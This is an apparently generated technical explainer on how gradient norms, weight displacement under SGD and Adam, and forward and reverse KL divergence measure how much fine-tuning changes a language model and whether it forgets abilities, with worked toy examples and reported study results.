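# Gradient norms and KL divergence as measures of how much fine-tuning changes a language model

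## Three kinds of change: weights, outputs and abilities

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of general text. It uses far less text than the original training and has a narrower aim, such as following instructions or answering chemistry questions. It also changes the model in unintended ways, and two common measures of how much it changes take little compute. The gradient norm is the length of a vector that every training step already computes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the model's predictions before and after fine-tuning. Neither directly measures people's main concern, whether the model has become worse at something it used to do.

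### Training in brief

A language model takes the text so far, called the prefix, and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the prefix "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to every other token. To write text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. The model is a long series of arithmetic operations, and the adjustable numbers in them are called weights. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. The last operation gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

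A toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, shows the arithmetic. Before fine-tuning, it gives them probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) after some prefix. Its only weights are the three logits, which are the logarithms of those probabilities, about (−0.36, −1.61, −2.30).

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For language models the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. If the correct token in the toy is B, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If it is A, the loss is only 0.36. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss, one for each weight, and each derivative is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. In its simplest form, a training step moves every weight against its derivative:

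$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha \nabla L$$

θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and α for the learning rate, a small number set by the person running the training. With a softmax, the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. So when B is correct, the toy model's gradient is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). A step with α = 0.1 changes the probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to about (0.674, 0.224, 0.102). A step with α = 1 instead changes them to about (0.394, 0.504, 0.102), making B more likely than A.

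Pretraining repeats these steps over an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and the correct token is the one that comes next in the text. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same loss but replaces the web text with prompts and fixed example answers, and usually computes the loss only on the answers.

Reinforcement learning (RL) has no example answers to copy. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, the model samples a completion to a prompt and a reward function scores it. The update then makes well-scored completions more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two training losses next to each other, which makes the difference easy to see:

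$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\beta}[\log \pi(y|x)] \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[A(x,y)\log \pi(y|x)]$$

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer and π is the model being trained. In SFT, the answers come from some outside source π_β. In RL, π generates them, and the advantage A is an answer's reward relative to other answers to the same prompt, so a bad answer can get a negative coefficient and become less likely. Text the model has just generated is called on-policy data. The model was already fairly likely to write it, whereas an SFT dataset can contain answers the model would almost never write.

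Either method can adjust all the weights or only a few. The most popular way to adjust a few is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives the formula W′ = W + γBA. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training changes only the thin matrices B and A, whose product, scaled by the constant γ, is the update. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights, and the smallest possible LoRA for it has about 3 million.

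### Three questions in one

"How much did fine-tuning change the model?" can mean three things. It can mean how far the weights moved, as a distance in a space with one dimension per weight. The gradient norm is relevant to this distance because it helps determine the size of each training step. The question can also mean how much the next-token probabilities changed on some set of prefixes, which KL divergence measures. Or it can mean which abilities the model lost, which is called forgetting.

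In *Finetuning*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, Hewitt and Ma discuss the common intuition that fine-tuning works because the model does not stray "too far" from its pretrained state, and they consider two ways to measure that distance. The first is the straight-line distance between the old and new weights, but they object that this treats every weight alike when perhaps some should move a lot and others hardly at all. The second is the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, but they point out that a large change in the predictions is sometimes the goal.

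The three kinds of change depend on each other in only one direction. Models with identical weights give identical outputs, and models with identical outputs on every prefix have identical abilities. But the size of a change in the weights does not determine the size of the change in the outputs.

The clearest example of weights changing while outputs stay the same is a swap of two hidden units. A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function σ, and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. The layer adds up what its units pass on, so their order doesn't matter. For example, a layer with one input x and two units might compute 1·σ(3x) + 2·σ(x). Swapping the units along with their connections gives 2·σ(x) + 1·σ(3x), which is the same function, but the four weights have changed from (3, 1, 1, 2) to (1, 2, 3, 1), a distance of about 3.2. *Parameter Symmetries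 Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the general identity for a layer of any width, and *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves it for the feed-forward layers of transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models. Fine-tuning is very unlikely to produce an exact swap, so the example shows that weights can change without affecting outputs, but not how often real runs change the weights with little effect on outputs.

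A tiny change in the weights can also cause a huge change in the outputs. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a few particular weights of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, to zero. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose from 9.59 to 42,024 on a standard text sample, which means the loss rose from about 2.3 to 10.6. Not every model breaks so easily, or at least not by the same method, because zeroing weights chosen by size in five other models had no measurable effect. OLMo-7B's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of four-option science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Its ability to generate text had collapsed, but it could often still rank the right option above the three wrong ones.

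Outputs can also change while abilities stay the same. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of the Jurafsky and Martin textbook, shows that dividing every logit by 0.5 before the softmax raises the probability of "all" after "So long and thanks for" from 0.44 to 0.59. The less likely words become even less likely, but the ranking stays the same. Fine-tuning that doubled every logit would have the same effect, and the model's score would not change on a test that marks only the most probable answer. Hewitt and Ma give the more natural example of a model that learned mostly from English and then learns to translate into Tamil. Its predictions have to change a great deal, but its English training remains useful throughout.

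Finally, a model can lose a graded ability while its outputs barely change. Suppose the toy model's probabilities after another prefix are (0.41, 0.39, 0.20), and A is correct. If fine-tuning changes them to (0.39, 0.41, 0.20), the top choice switches from A to B, and a test that grades the top choice now marks the answer wrong.

### What studies count as forgetting

In most of this research, forgetting means a drop in scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a way of marking the answers. Researchers test the model before and after fine-tuning, using benchmarks unrelated to what it was fine-tuned on. For example, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. *Industrial-Instruction*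 (2026) calls this before-and-after testing a widely adopted protocol and applies it with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with 14,042 questions in its test set.

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, cites a case in which continued training lowered a model's score on the social science part of MMLU from 36.18% to 26.06%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

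The definition leaves open some choices that affect the result, most obviously which benchmarks to average. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) leaves out two benchmarks on which its models improved after fine-tuning, on the grounds that improvement isn't forgetting. That is defensible, but the resulting figure is the average drop in score on only the benchmarks that got worse, which is larger than the average over all of them.

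An average score can also hide changes within a single benchmark. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat on 6,400 instruction examples and tested it on the harder ARC questions. Accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the original on just 67.2% of the questions. Some of the changed answers must have gone from one wrong option to another, so the loss of knowledge is smaller than that figure suggests, but it could easily be larger than two points. Kalajdzievski therefore defines forgetting by how badly the new model predicts the old model's tokens, a measure closely related to KL divergence. Because this measures change in the outputs, a study that uses it cannot also provide independent evidence that output change predicts lost abilities.

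In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) also use only benchmark answers, but compare them question by question. A question that the model got right before post-training and wrong after counts as forgotten, and one that went from wrong to right counts separately as a gain. They argue that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They also correct for guessing, because a model that guesses will turn some right answers into wrong ones without having lost any knowledge. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, then by their formula, guessing accounts for 2 percentage points of right-to-wrong changes (the paper's own worked example subtracts about 4, which doesn't follow from the formula).

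Under any scoring rule, a wrong answer can have more than one cause. Harmon and colleagues found that models with heavy extra training on code sometimes followed their reply to a plain factual question with a block of code, which made the answer hard to extract. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. The models had mostly stopped stating the fact in the expected form, rather than lost the fact itself, and the researchers accept that some of what they count as forgetting may be this kind of change.

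Forgetting is defined by benchmarks, so the direct way to measure it is to run them, but no finite list of benchmarks covers everything a general-purpose model can do. Shenfeld and colleagues call the set of prior tasks "vast or even unbounded", and any selection from it can miss an ability the model has lost. Benchmarks can also be expensive. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one leaderboard spent about $40,000 to test 9 models on 9 benchmarks for agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), or roughly $500 for each model on each benchmark. Multiple-choice exams are far cheaper, but a researcher who compares dozens of training settings, with several saved versions of each model, has to pay to test every version.

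The gradient norm, by contrast, takes almost no extra computation to measure during training. Estimating KL divergence requires running the original and fine-tuned models on some text, which can be the fine-tuning data, but nobody has to write or mark any questions.

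## The gradient norm and the distance the weights move

A model with 8 billion trainable weights has a gradient with 8 billion entries. The gradient norm is the length of that vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

$$\|g\| = \sqrt{\sum_{W} \sum_{i,j} \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right)^2}$$

The outer sum runs over the weight tensors (the arrays, mostly matrices, that hold the weights), and the inner sum runs over the entries of each tensor. To get the derivatives, the training program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss. It then runs a backward pass, applying the chain rule from the loss back to the first layer, and stores one derivative for each weight. In the three-token toy model with B as the correct token, the gradient is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). The squares of its entries add up to 1.14, so the norm is 1.07.

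Most training programs already compute the gradient norm because gradient clipping uses it. The person running the training sets a limit c, and whenever the norm exceeds c, the program multiplies the gradient by c/‖g‖, which reduces its length to c without changing its direction. With a limit of 1.0, the toy gradient shrinks to (0.66, −0.75, 0.09). PyTorch, the usual software library for this work, reports the norm before clipping, so the logged norm can be 30 at a step where the update used a gradient of length 1.

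Clipping is meant to limit spikes in the gradient norm. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) describes a run without clipping in which the norm had a median of 32 and exceeded 163 only once, at step 558, when it was 727.

### Surprising text gives large gradients

The previous section used the gradient at the logits without deriving it. Write z for the logits, p for the probabilities and c for the correct token. The loss is then

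$$L = -\ln p_c = -z_c + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to z_i is e^{z_i} divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is p_i. The first term contributes −1 when i is the correct token and nothing otherwise. So the gradient at the logits is p − y, where y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. For the toy model's probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), this gives:

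| Correct token | Loss | Gradient p − y | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (most likely) | 0.36 | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.37 |
| B | 1.61 | (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) | 1.07 |
| C (least likely) | 2.30 | (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) | 1.16 |

Text to which the model assigns low probability therefore produces larger gradients, but only up to a limit. The correct token contributes (1 − p_c)² to the squared norm at the logits. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p_c, so their squares add up to at most (1 − p_c)². The norm at the logits therefore lies between 1 − p_c and √2(1 − p_c), and never exceeds √2, about 1.41. The loss, however, can grow without limit. A token with a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6, and a token with a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8, yet the norm at the logits is between 0.99 and 1.41 for both.

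In a real model the logits are computed from the weights, so the backward pass multiplies p − y by the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, which can be large. The last layer, for example, computes the logits as z = Uh, where U is a weight matrix and h is the model's internal vector for the prefix. The gradient for U has norm ‖p − y‖·‖h‖, so if h has norm 50, that one matrix can contribute up to 71. Multiplying by these derivatives can produce a gradient norm of 727 even though no single token contributes more than 1.41 at the logits.

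In RL, the gradient is multiplied by the advantage A, so at the logits it is A(p − y). If every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes no gradient, however surprising the tokens in the answers are. A small gradient norm in RL may therefore mean only that the rewards barely varied.

### Averaging, and other things that change the reading

The gradient norm in a training log is normally the norm of the batch gradient, the average of the individual examples' gradients. A per-layer norm sums the squares over one layer's tensors only. A per-example norm uses the gradient of a single example, and it takes extra computation because an ordinary backward pass adds the examples' gradients together.

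The batch gradient norm can be zero even when every per-example norm is above zero, because gradients from different examples can cancel. Suppose that after the toy prefix the next token is A in 70% of the examples, B in 20% and C in 10%, exactly as the model predicts. The average per-example norm is then 0.59, but the average gradient is 0.7·(−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) + 0.2·(0.7, −0.8, 0.1) + 0.1·(0.7, 0.2, −0.9), which is zero in every entry. On-policy data follows the model's predictions in the same way, because the model samples tokens according to its own probabilities. An RL gradient would therefore average out to zero if all the advantages were equal, so only differences in reward can make the average nonzero.

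*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) reports an extreme case in BERT-base, an older model trained to fill in missing words. It measures the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's last internal vector. With the Barlow Twins objective, the per-example gradients were about 60 times as large as with next-sentence prediction, in which the model predicts whether one sentence follows another. But the Barlow Twins gradients cancelled almost entirely across examples, while the next-sentence gradients mostly pointed in the same direction. They did so because BERT predicted "is next" for 88% of the inputs when this was true of only 50%, and so repeatedly made the same mistake.

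Cancellation is also why the norm depends on the batch size. If G is the average gradient over all the training data and σ² is the variance of the per-example gradients around it (summed over all the weights), then a batch of B randomly drawn examples has

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_B\|^2 = \|G\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

With ‖G‖ = 0.1 and σ = 3, the typical norm is 1.07 for a batch of 8 and 0.28 for a batch of 128, even though the model and the data are the same. Per-example gradients often vary a lot in fine-tuning, so much of the logged norm can be noise when batches are small.

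The gradient norm depends even more on how the loss combines tokens. Summing over a 500-token answer gives a norm 500 times as large as averaging does. Shiromani's median of 32 comes from a loss that sums over whole answers. A clipping limit of 1.0, common elsewhere, would have scaled down the gradient on most steps of that run.

LoRA also changes the reported gradient norm, because the training program computes it only over the added matrices B and A in W + γBA. If G is the gradient for W in full fine-tuning, the chain rule gives γGAᵀ as the gradient for B and γBᵀG for A. B usually starts at zero, so at the first step the gradient for A is zero and the norm is γ‖GAᵀ‖, which doubles if γ doubles. The norm therefore depends on γ and on the random starting values of A, even though neither has affected the model's predictions yet and the model is still identical to the pretrained one.

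If one project reports a gradient norm of 0.5 and another reports 5, we can't tell which model is changing more unless the batch size, the loss and the set of trained weights all match.

### Path length and displacement

Even with all of those fixed, the norm describes one step, and the question is how far the weights get over the whole run. Under plain gradient descent (SGD), a step moves the weights by the learning rate α times the norm. Adding up these lengths gives the path length. The weight displacement is the straight line from start to finish, so it can't be longer:

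$$\|\theta_T - \theta_0\| \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t \|g_t\|$$

If a run takes 100 steps with gradient norm 1 and learning rate 0.01, each step has length 0.01 and the path length is 1.0. If all the steps point in the same direction, the displacement is also 1.0. If they point in random directions, the dot products between different steps average to zero, so the squared displacement is about 100 × 0.01² and the displacement is about 0.1. If each step undoes the one before, the displacement is 0. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) records the ratio of displacement to path length during training and calls it path efficiency. It would be 1, 0.1 and 0 in these three cases, although the gradient norm is 1 at every step in all of them.

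Real fine-tuning seems to follow a somewhat straighter path than a random walk at first and a less straight one later. Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, with SFT at a constant learning rate and measured the displacement as a fraction of the length of the original weight vector. The displacement grew from 0.0014 at the first checkpoint, step 50, to 0.0060 at step 600. This is a factor of 4.3 for 12 times as many steps, compared with 3.5 for a random walk and 12 for a straight line. In a longer run, the displacement reached 0.017 at step 10,000. This is 2.8 times the displacement at step 600 after almost 17 times as many steps, while a random walk would give a factor of 4.1, so later steps must have partly undone earlier ones. These comparisons assume that the steps stay about equally long, which is a reasonable approximation for the optimizer used here.

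Singh, He and colleagues (2024), in *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, saw this directly in an image classifier trained from scratch with SGD. They measured the angle between the weights' net movement in one pass through the data and their net movement in the next. A short while into training, the angle exceeded 90 degrees, so each pass undid part of the previous pass's movement. Fine-tuning a language model is a very different setting, but *PRISM* (2026) reports something similar for RL on two language models. Most of the displacement over 960 steps came in the first 200 to 400, after which it levelled off.

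Path length also doesn't measure the direction of the path. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) tracked whether student models drifted towards or away from a preference for owls over their first 100 fine-tuning steps. For a given student, the path lengths were nearly the same in both cases.

### Why Adam mostly ignores the size of the gradient

The inequality above holds for SGD, but almost nobody fine-tunes language models with SGD. The standard choice is Adam, or its variant AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization* (2024) sets out the update, which in slightly different notation is, for each weight separately:

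$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, \frac{m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)}}$$

m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. Typical values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m looks back over roughly 10 steps and v over roughly 1,000. Both start at zero, and the divisions by 1 − βᵗ correct for that. Implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

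At the first step, the corrected m is g and the corrected v is g², so the fraction is g/|g|, which is +1 or −1. Every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by exactly the learning rate. With N such weights, the step has length α√N, whatever the gradient norm. In the toy with α = 0.1, the first Adam step has length 0.17 whether the correct token is A or C, though the gradient norms are 0.37 and 1.16. For a model with 8 billion weights and a learning rate of 0.00001, the first step is about 0.9 long. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) also finds that the size of the first update in each layer depends only on that layer's learning rate.

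The SGD inequality does not hold for Adam. In the toy example where A is correct, α‖g‖ is 0.037, but Adam moves the weights more than four times that distance.

After the first step the cancellation is less exact. If a weight's gradient keeps the same sign and size, m/√v stays near 1 and the weight keeps moving by about α per step. If the gradient is pure noise around zero, m mostly averages out while v doesn't, and the typical move is √((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) times α, or 0.23α. The length of an Adam step therefore depends on how consistent recent gradients are, not on how large they are. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) points out that single updates can exceed α and proves a bound on their average size. Shiromani puts the maximum at about 3α, reached for only a few steps. *Understanding AdamW through Proximal Methods and Scale-Freeness* (2022) plotted the size of every update during the training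 of several image classifiers, and with AdamW the sizes stayed in a narrow range throughout.

Adam can't cancel a sudden change in gradient size. If all gradients had been ten times as large from the beginning, m and √v would both be ten times as large and the steps would be identical. But m reacts to a spike much faster than v does. Shiromani's spike was about 23 times the median. If every weight's gradient grew by that factor for one step, the formulas give a move of roughly 1.9α, about eight times the typical move under pure noise, which is why clipping still helps with Adam.

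An older experiment fits this account well. Yang and Ma (2022), in *Improving Stability of Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models via Component-Wise Gradient Norm Clipping*, fine-tuned a large version of BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical. They clipped the gradient of each component of the network separately and tried several limits, with these scores over repeated runs:

| Clipping limit | Mean score | Standard deviation |
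|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 62.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 61.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 61.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 57.3 | 15.4 |

Under SGD, cutting the clipping limit from 1 to 0.01 could make training up to 100 times slower. Here it made no visible difference, presumably because Adam scaled the shortened gradients back up. A limit of 5 did not clip the spikes, and results became erratic.

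### How far SFT, RL and distillation move the weights

The gradient norm can't give the displacement, so it has to be measured by subtracting the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) does this for five ways of training a model in mathematical reasoning. Its figures are the length of the change in each weight matrix, averaged over the matrices, so they are smaller than the displacement of the whole model.

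| Method | What the model trains on | Average update norm |
|---|---|---|
| Offline distillation | Fixed text written by a stronger "teacher" model | 21.24 |
| SFT | Fixed worked solutions | 10.75 |
| On-policy distillation | Its own text, with a teacher's predictions as the target | 1.46 |
| DPO (direct preference optimization) | Fixed pairs of a better and a worse answer | 0.79 |
| RL (an algorithm called DAPO) | Its own answers, weighted by reward | 0.01 |

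According to the paper's text, SFT and distillation moved the weights 10 to 100 times further than RL, but its table gives a factor of about 1,000 for SFT and 2,000 for offline distillation.

Much of that gap may have causes other than the training methods. In the researchers' own training runs, the learning rate was 0.00001 for SFT and 0.000001 for RL, which with Adam makes each SFT step ten times as long as an RL step. SFT also stopped when the loss flattened out, and RL when the reward did. The offline distillation figure comes from a downloaded model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the SFT run started from Qwen3-8B-Base. Even so, the RL distance of 0.01 is remarkably small. At RL's learning rate, one full-length Adam step in a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights (a common size in models like these) is 0.004 long, so the entire RL run ended only two or three such steps from where it started.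 Either nearly all of the movement cancelled out, or some updates were lost to rounding, which can happen when training stores the weights at low precision.

Shiromani's measurements make it possible to separate the method from the settings, at least in part. In Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released the weights from every stage, SFT moved the weights by 15% to 16% of their length. The RL stages moved them by 0.06% to 0.15%, and the DPO stages by 0.04% to 0.09%. That is again a gap of a hundred times or more. But Shiromani also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with SFT and DPO at the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps:

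| Learning rate | SFT displacement | DPO displacement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 0.13% | 0.032% | 4.1 |
| 0.000005 | 0.60% | 0.29% | 2.1 |
| 0.00005 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 1.2 |

With equal settings, the gap in displacement between SFT and DPO is small, and it shrinks as the learning rate rises. The learning rate has a much larger effect. Raising it a hundredfold multiplied SFT's displacement by 28 and DPO's by 94. Shiromani did not compare SFT with RL at matched settings, so RL may be different. But much of the hundredfold gap among the released models probably comes from the gentler settings that developers choose for DPO and RL.

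Another of Shiromani's experiments supports this. Two repeats of a published DPO recipe on a smaller Olmo model, with the data in different orders, ended at displacements of 0.0859% and 0.0855%, compared with 0.0852% for the developers' own model. The gradients must have differed at nearly every step, but the distance hardly changed, so the recipe seems to determine the distance almost completely.

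Other comparisons of RL and SFT also show much smaller gaps than Cai and colleagues' table. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models both ways and found that SFT changed the weights 2.4 times as much as RL in one and 6.9 times as much in the other. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found hardly any gap on Qwen3-14B, where RL changed the weights slightly less in total than one SFT variant and about as much as another. When RL follows SFT on the same model, RL usually changes the weights less, and *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) argues that this change is too small to undo the damage from excessive SFT. LoRA seems to reduce movement further. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), full RL fine-tuning changed the main weight matrices by about 0.11% and RL with LoRA changed them by about 0.015%, although the full run used a 14-billion-weight model and the LoRA run used a 32-billion-weight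 model.

In practice, RL tends to move weights less than SFT does. The difference ranges from none to a thousandfold, and without the learning rates and step counts, it is hard to tell how much of it is due to RL itself.

### Which layers change

A global norm or displacement combines all the layers. Practitioners often assume that fine-tuning mainly changes the later layers, those nearest the output, so they freeze the early ones or give them lower learning rates. Billa's April 2026 study tested this assumption in 240 training runs on 15 models with 110 million to 6.9 billion weights.

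Billa measured change in the representations, the internal vectors that each layer passes to the next, rather than in the weights. For each run, Billa put 290 fixed inputs through the model before and after fine-tuning and compared the two sets of vectors at seven depths. The comparison used Procrustes distance, which is the difference that remains after one set is rotated to match the other as closely as possible. It is 0 if the sets are identical up to a rotation and about 1.41 if they are unrelated. The slope of a straight line fitted to the seven distances is positive if change grows towards the output. It was positive in 189 of the 190 standard runs and barely below zero in the other.

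One possible explanation is that the later layers take bigger steps. They are closer to the loss and tend to receive larger gradients. Adam should cancel much of that difference, but Billa's standard setting also gave each layer a learning rate 5% lower than that of the layer above it. The slope was still positive with a uniform learning rate. To remove all differences in step size, Billa ran a control that rescaled each layer's update after every AdamW step to exactly 0.1% of the length of that layer's weights, keeping its direction.

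Under this control, the result depended on how the model was built. In a sequential transformer layer, the feed-forward part reads the output of the attention part. In a parallel one, both read the same input and the layer adds their outputs. Among the small models, with 110 million to 350 million weights, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 combinations of model and training objective for sequential models. For parallel models, Billa counts 2 of 8, with a third at +0.018. Most of the failures involved contrastive objectives such as Barlow Twins, which train a model to give similar vectors to two versions of the same sentence. These matter less here, because SFT is next-token prediction, and for that objective the slopes were:

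| Model | Layer type | Standard slope | Equal-step slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |

The difference between the layer types did not replicate in larger models. The equal-step slope was 0.099 for OPT-1.3B and 0.265 for Pythia-1.4B, though each figure comes from a single run.

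So unequal step sizes explain the whole slope in one of these models, part of it in another, and none of it in the two sequential models. The cause of the rest is unclear. Billa attributes it to the model's structure, with later layers more specialised to the task. But a layer's representation also reflects every change made in the layers below it, so we would expect some growth towards the output even if later layers were no more specialised. Pythia-160m shows that this accumulation alone doesn't guarantee a slope. Whatever the cause, the size of a layer's steps doesn't reliably indicate how much its representations change.

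### Measuring the distance directly

If both checkpoints exist, the distance between them can be calculated directly instead of estimated from gradient norms. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the new and old weights, with the subtraction done in 32-bit precision. This doesn't require any text or running the model. With LoRA, the difference for each matrix is γBA. Dividing the distance by the length of the original weights makes models of different sizes roughly comparable. The same calculation works layer by layer, and *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) does it for the attention matrices of each layer. With several saved checkpoints, it can also show whether the model is still moving away from its starting point or mostly moving around at the same distance from it.

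Directly measuring how far the weights moved doesn't show how much fine-tuning changed the model in other ways. In *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026), fine-tuning changed one model's weights by 0.60% and another's by 0.51%, but the internal vectors for the same prompts changed by 28% in the first model and 87% in the second.

During a run, the gradient norm is still useful, more as a sign of trouble than as a measure of distance. The batch size and the loss function normally stay fixed within a run, so a jump from 32 to 727 means something happened at that step, such as a corrupted example or a learning rate that is too high. In RL, a norm that falls to zero can mean the model now gets the same reward for every answer, right or wrong, and has nothing left to learn from. Logging the norm for each component as well as for the whole model can help. Yang and Ma plotted the norms for the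 separate parts of one BERT layer in a successful run and in one that ended no better than always guessing the most common label. In the successful run, the norms stayed bounded and the parts changed at a similar pace. The gradients in the failed run were unbalanced across the parts, which a global norm would have hidden.

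## KL divergence between the pretrained and the fine-tuned model

The KL divergence starts from a single prediction. Write π0 for the reference model, which is usually the pretrained one, and π for the fine-tuned model. At a given prefix, the KL divergence from π0 to π is a sum over every token i in the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi) = \sum_i \pi_0(i)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(i)}{\pi(i)}$$

Each term in the sum is the logarithm of the ratio of a token's probabilities under the two models, weighted by the token's probability under the model written first. The total is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it has no upper limit. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

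Lambert describes KL as extra code length, the cross-entropy minus the entropy. KL(π0‖π) is also the amount by which fine-tuning raises the average loss on text that the original model writes. If the three-token toy model's probabilities change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the average loss on tokens sampled from the original model rises from 0.802 to 0.927. The difference, 0.126 before the losses are rounded, is KL(π0‖π).

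### Forward and reverse KL

Swapping the two models gives a different number. Forward KL is KL(π0‖π), averaged under the reference model, and reverse KL is KL(π‖π0), averaged under the fine-tuned one. For the change above, they are

$$0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.3} = 0.126$$

$$0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.2} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.1} = 0.161$$

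These are fairly close. They come apart if fine-tuning nearly removes token C:

| Fine-tuned probabilities | What happened to C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | Tripled | 0.126 | 0.161 |
| (0.7999, 0.2, 0.0001) | Nearly dropped | 0.597 | 0.106 |

The original model produced C one time in ten, and the fine-tuned model produces it one time in ten thousand. Forward KL weights C by 0.1 and multiplies that by ln 1000, which is 6.9. Reverse KL weights C by only 0.0001, so the loss of C has little effect on it, and nearly all of the 0.106 comes from the small rise in A. If C's probability fell to zero and A took up the difference, forward KL would be infinite and reverse KL would still be only 0.107. A model can therefore stop producing an output it used to produce quite often without much effect on its reverse KL. If it starts producing an output that the reference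 model almost never produced, reverse KL rises sharply and forward KL barely changes.

Losing outputs that the pretrained model used to produce seems more like forgetting than gaining new ones does, and Shenfeld and colleagues use forward KL to predict forgetting. In RL, though, training programs normally log reverse KL, because the available text was generated by the model being trained.

The terms "forward KL" and "reverse KL" can be misleading, so it is safer to go by the formula. Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* that SFT minimises a forward KL, but that divergence runs from the training data to the model and doesn't measure the distance from the pretrained model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses "reverse-KL" for KL(π0‖π), which most work on language models calls forward.

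### From one token to a whole answer

A language model also assigns a probability to each complete answer, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The same definition then applies with answers in place of tokens, but the sum runs over infinitely many possible answers, so nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. The logarithm of a product is a sum, however, which lets the KL of a whole answer y to a prompt x split into one term per token:

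$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)$$

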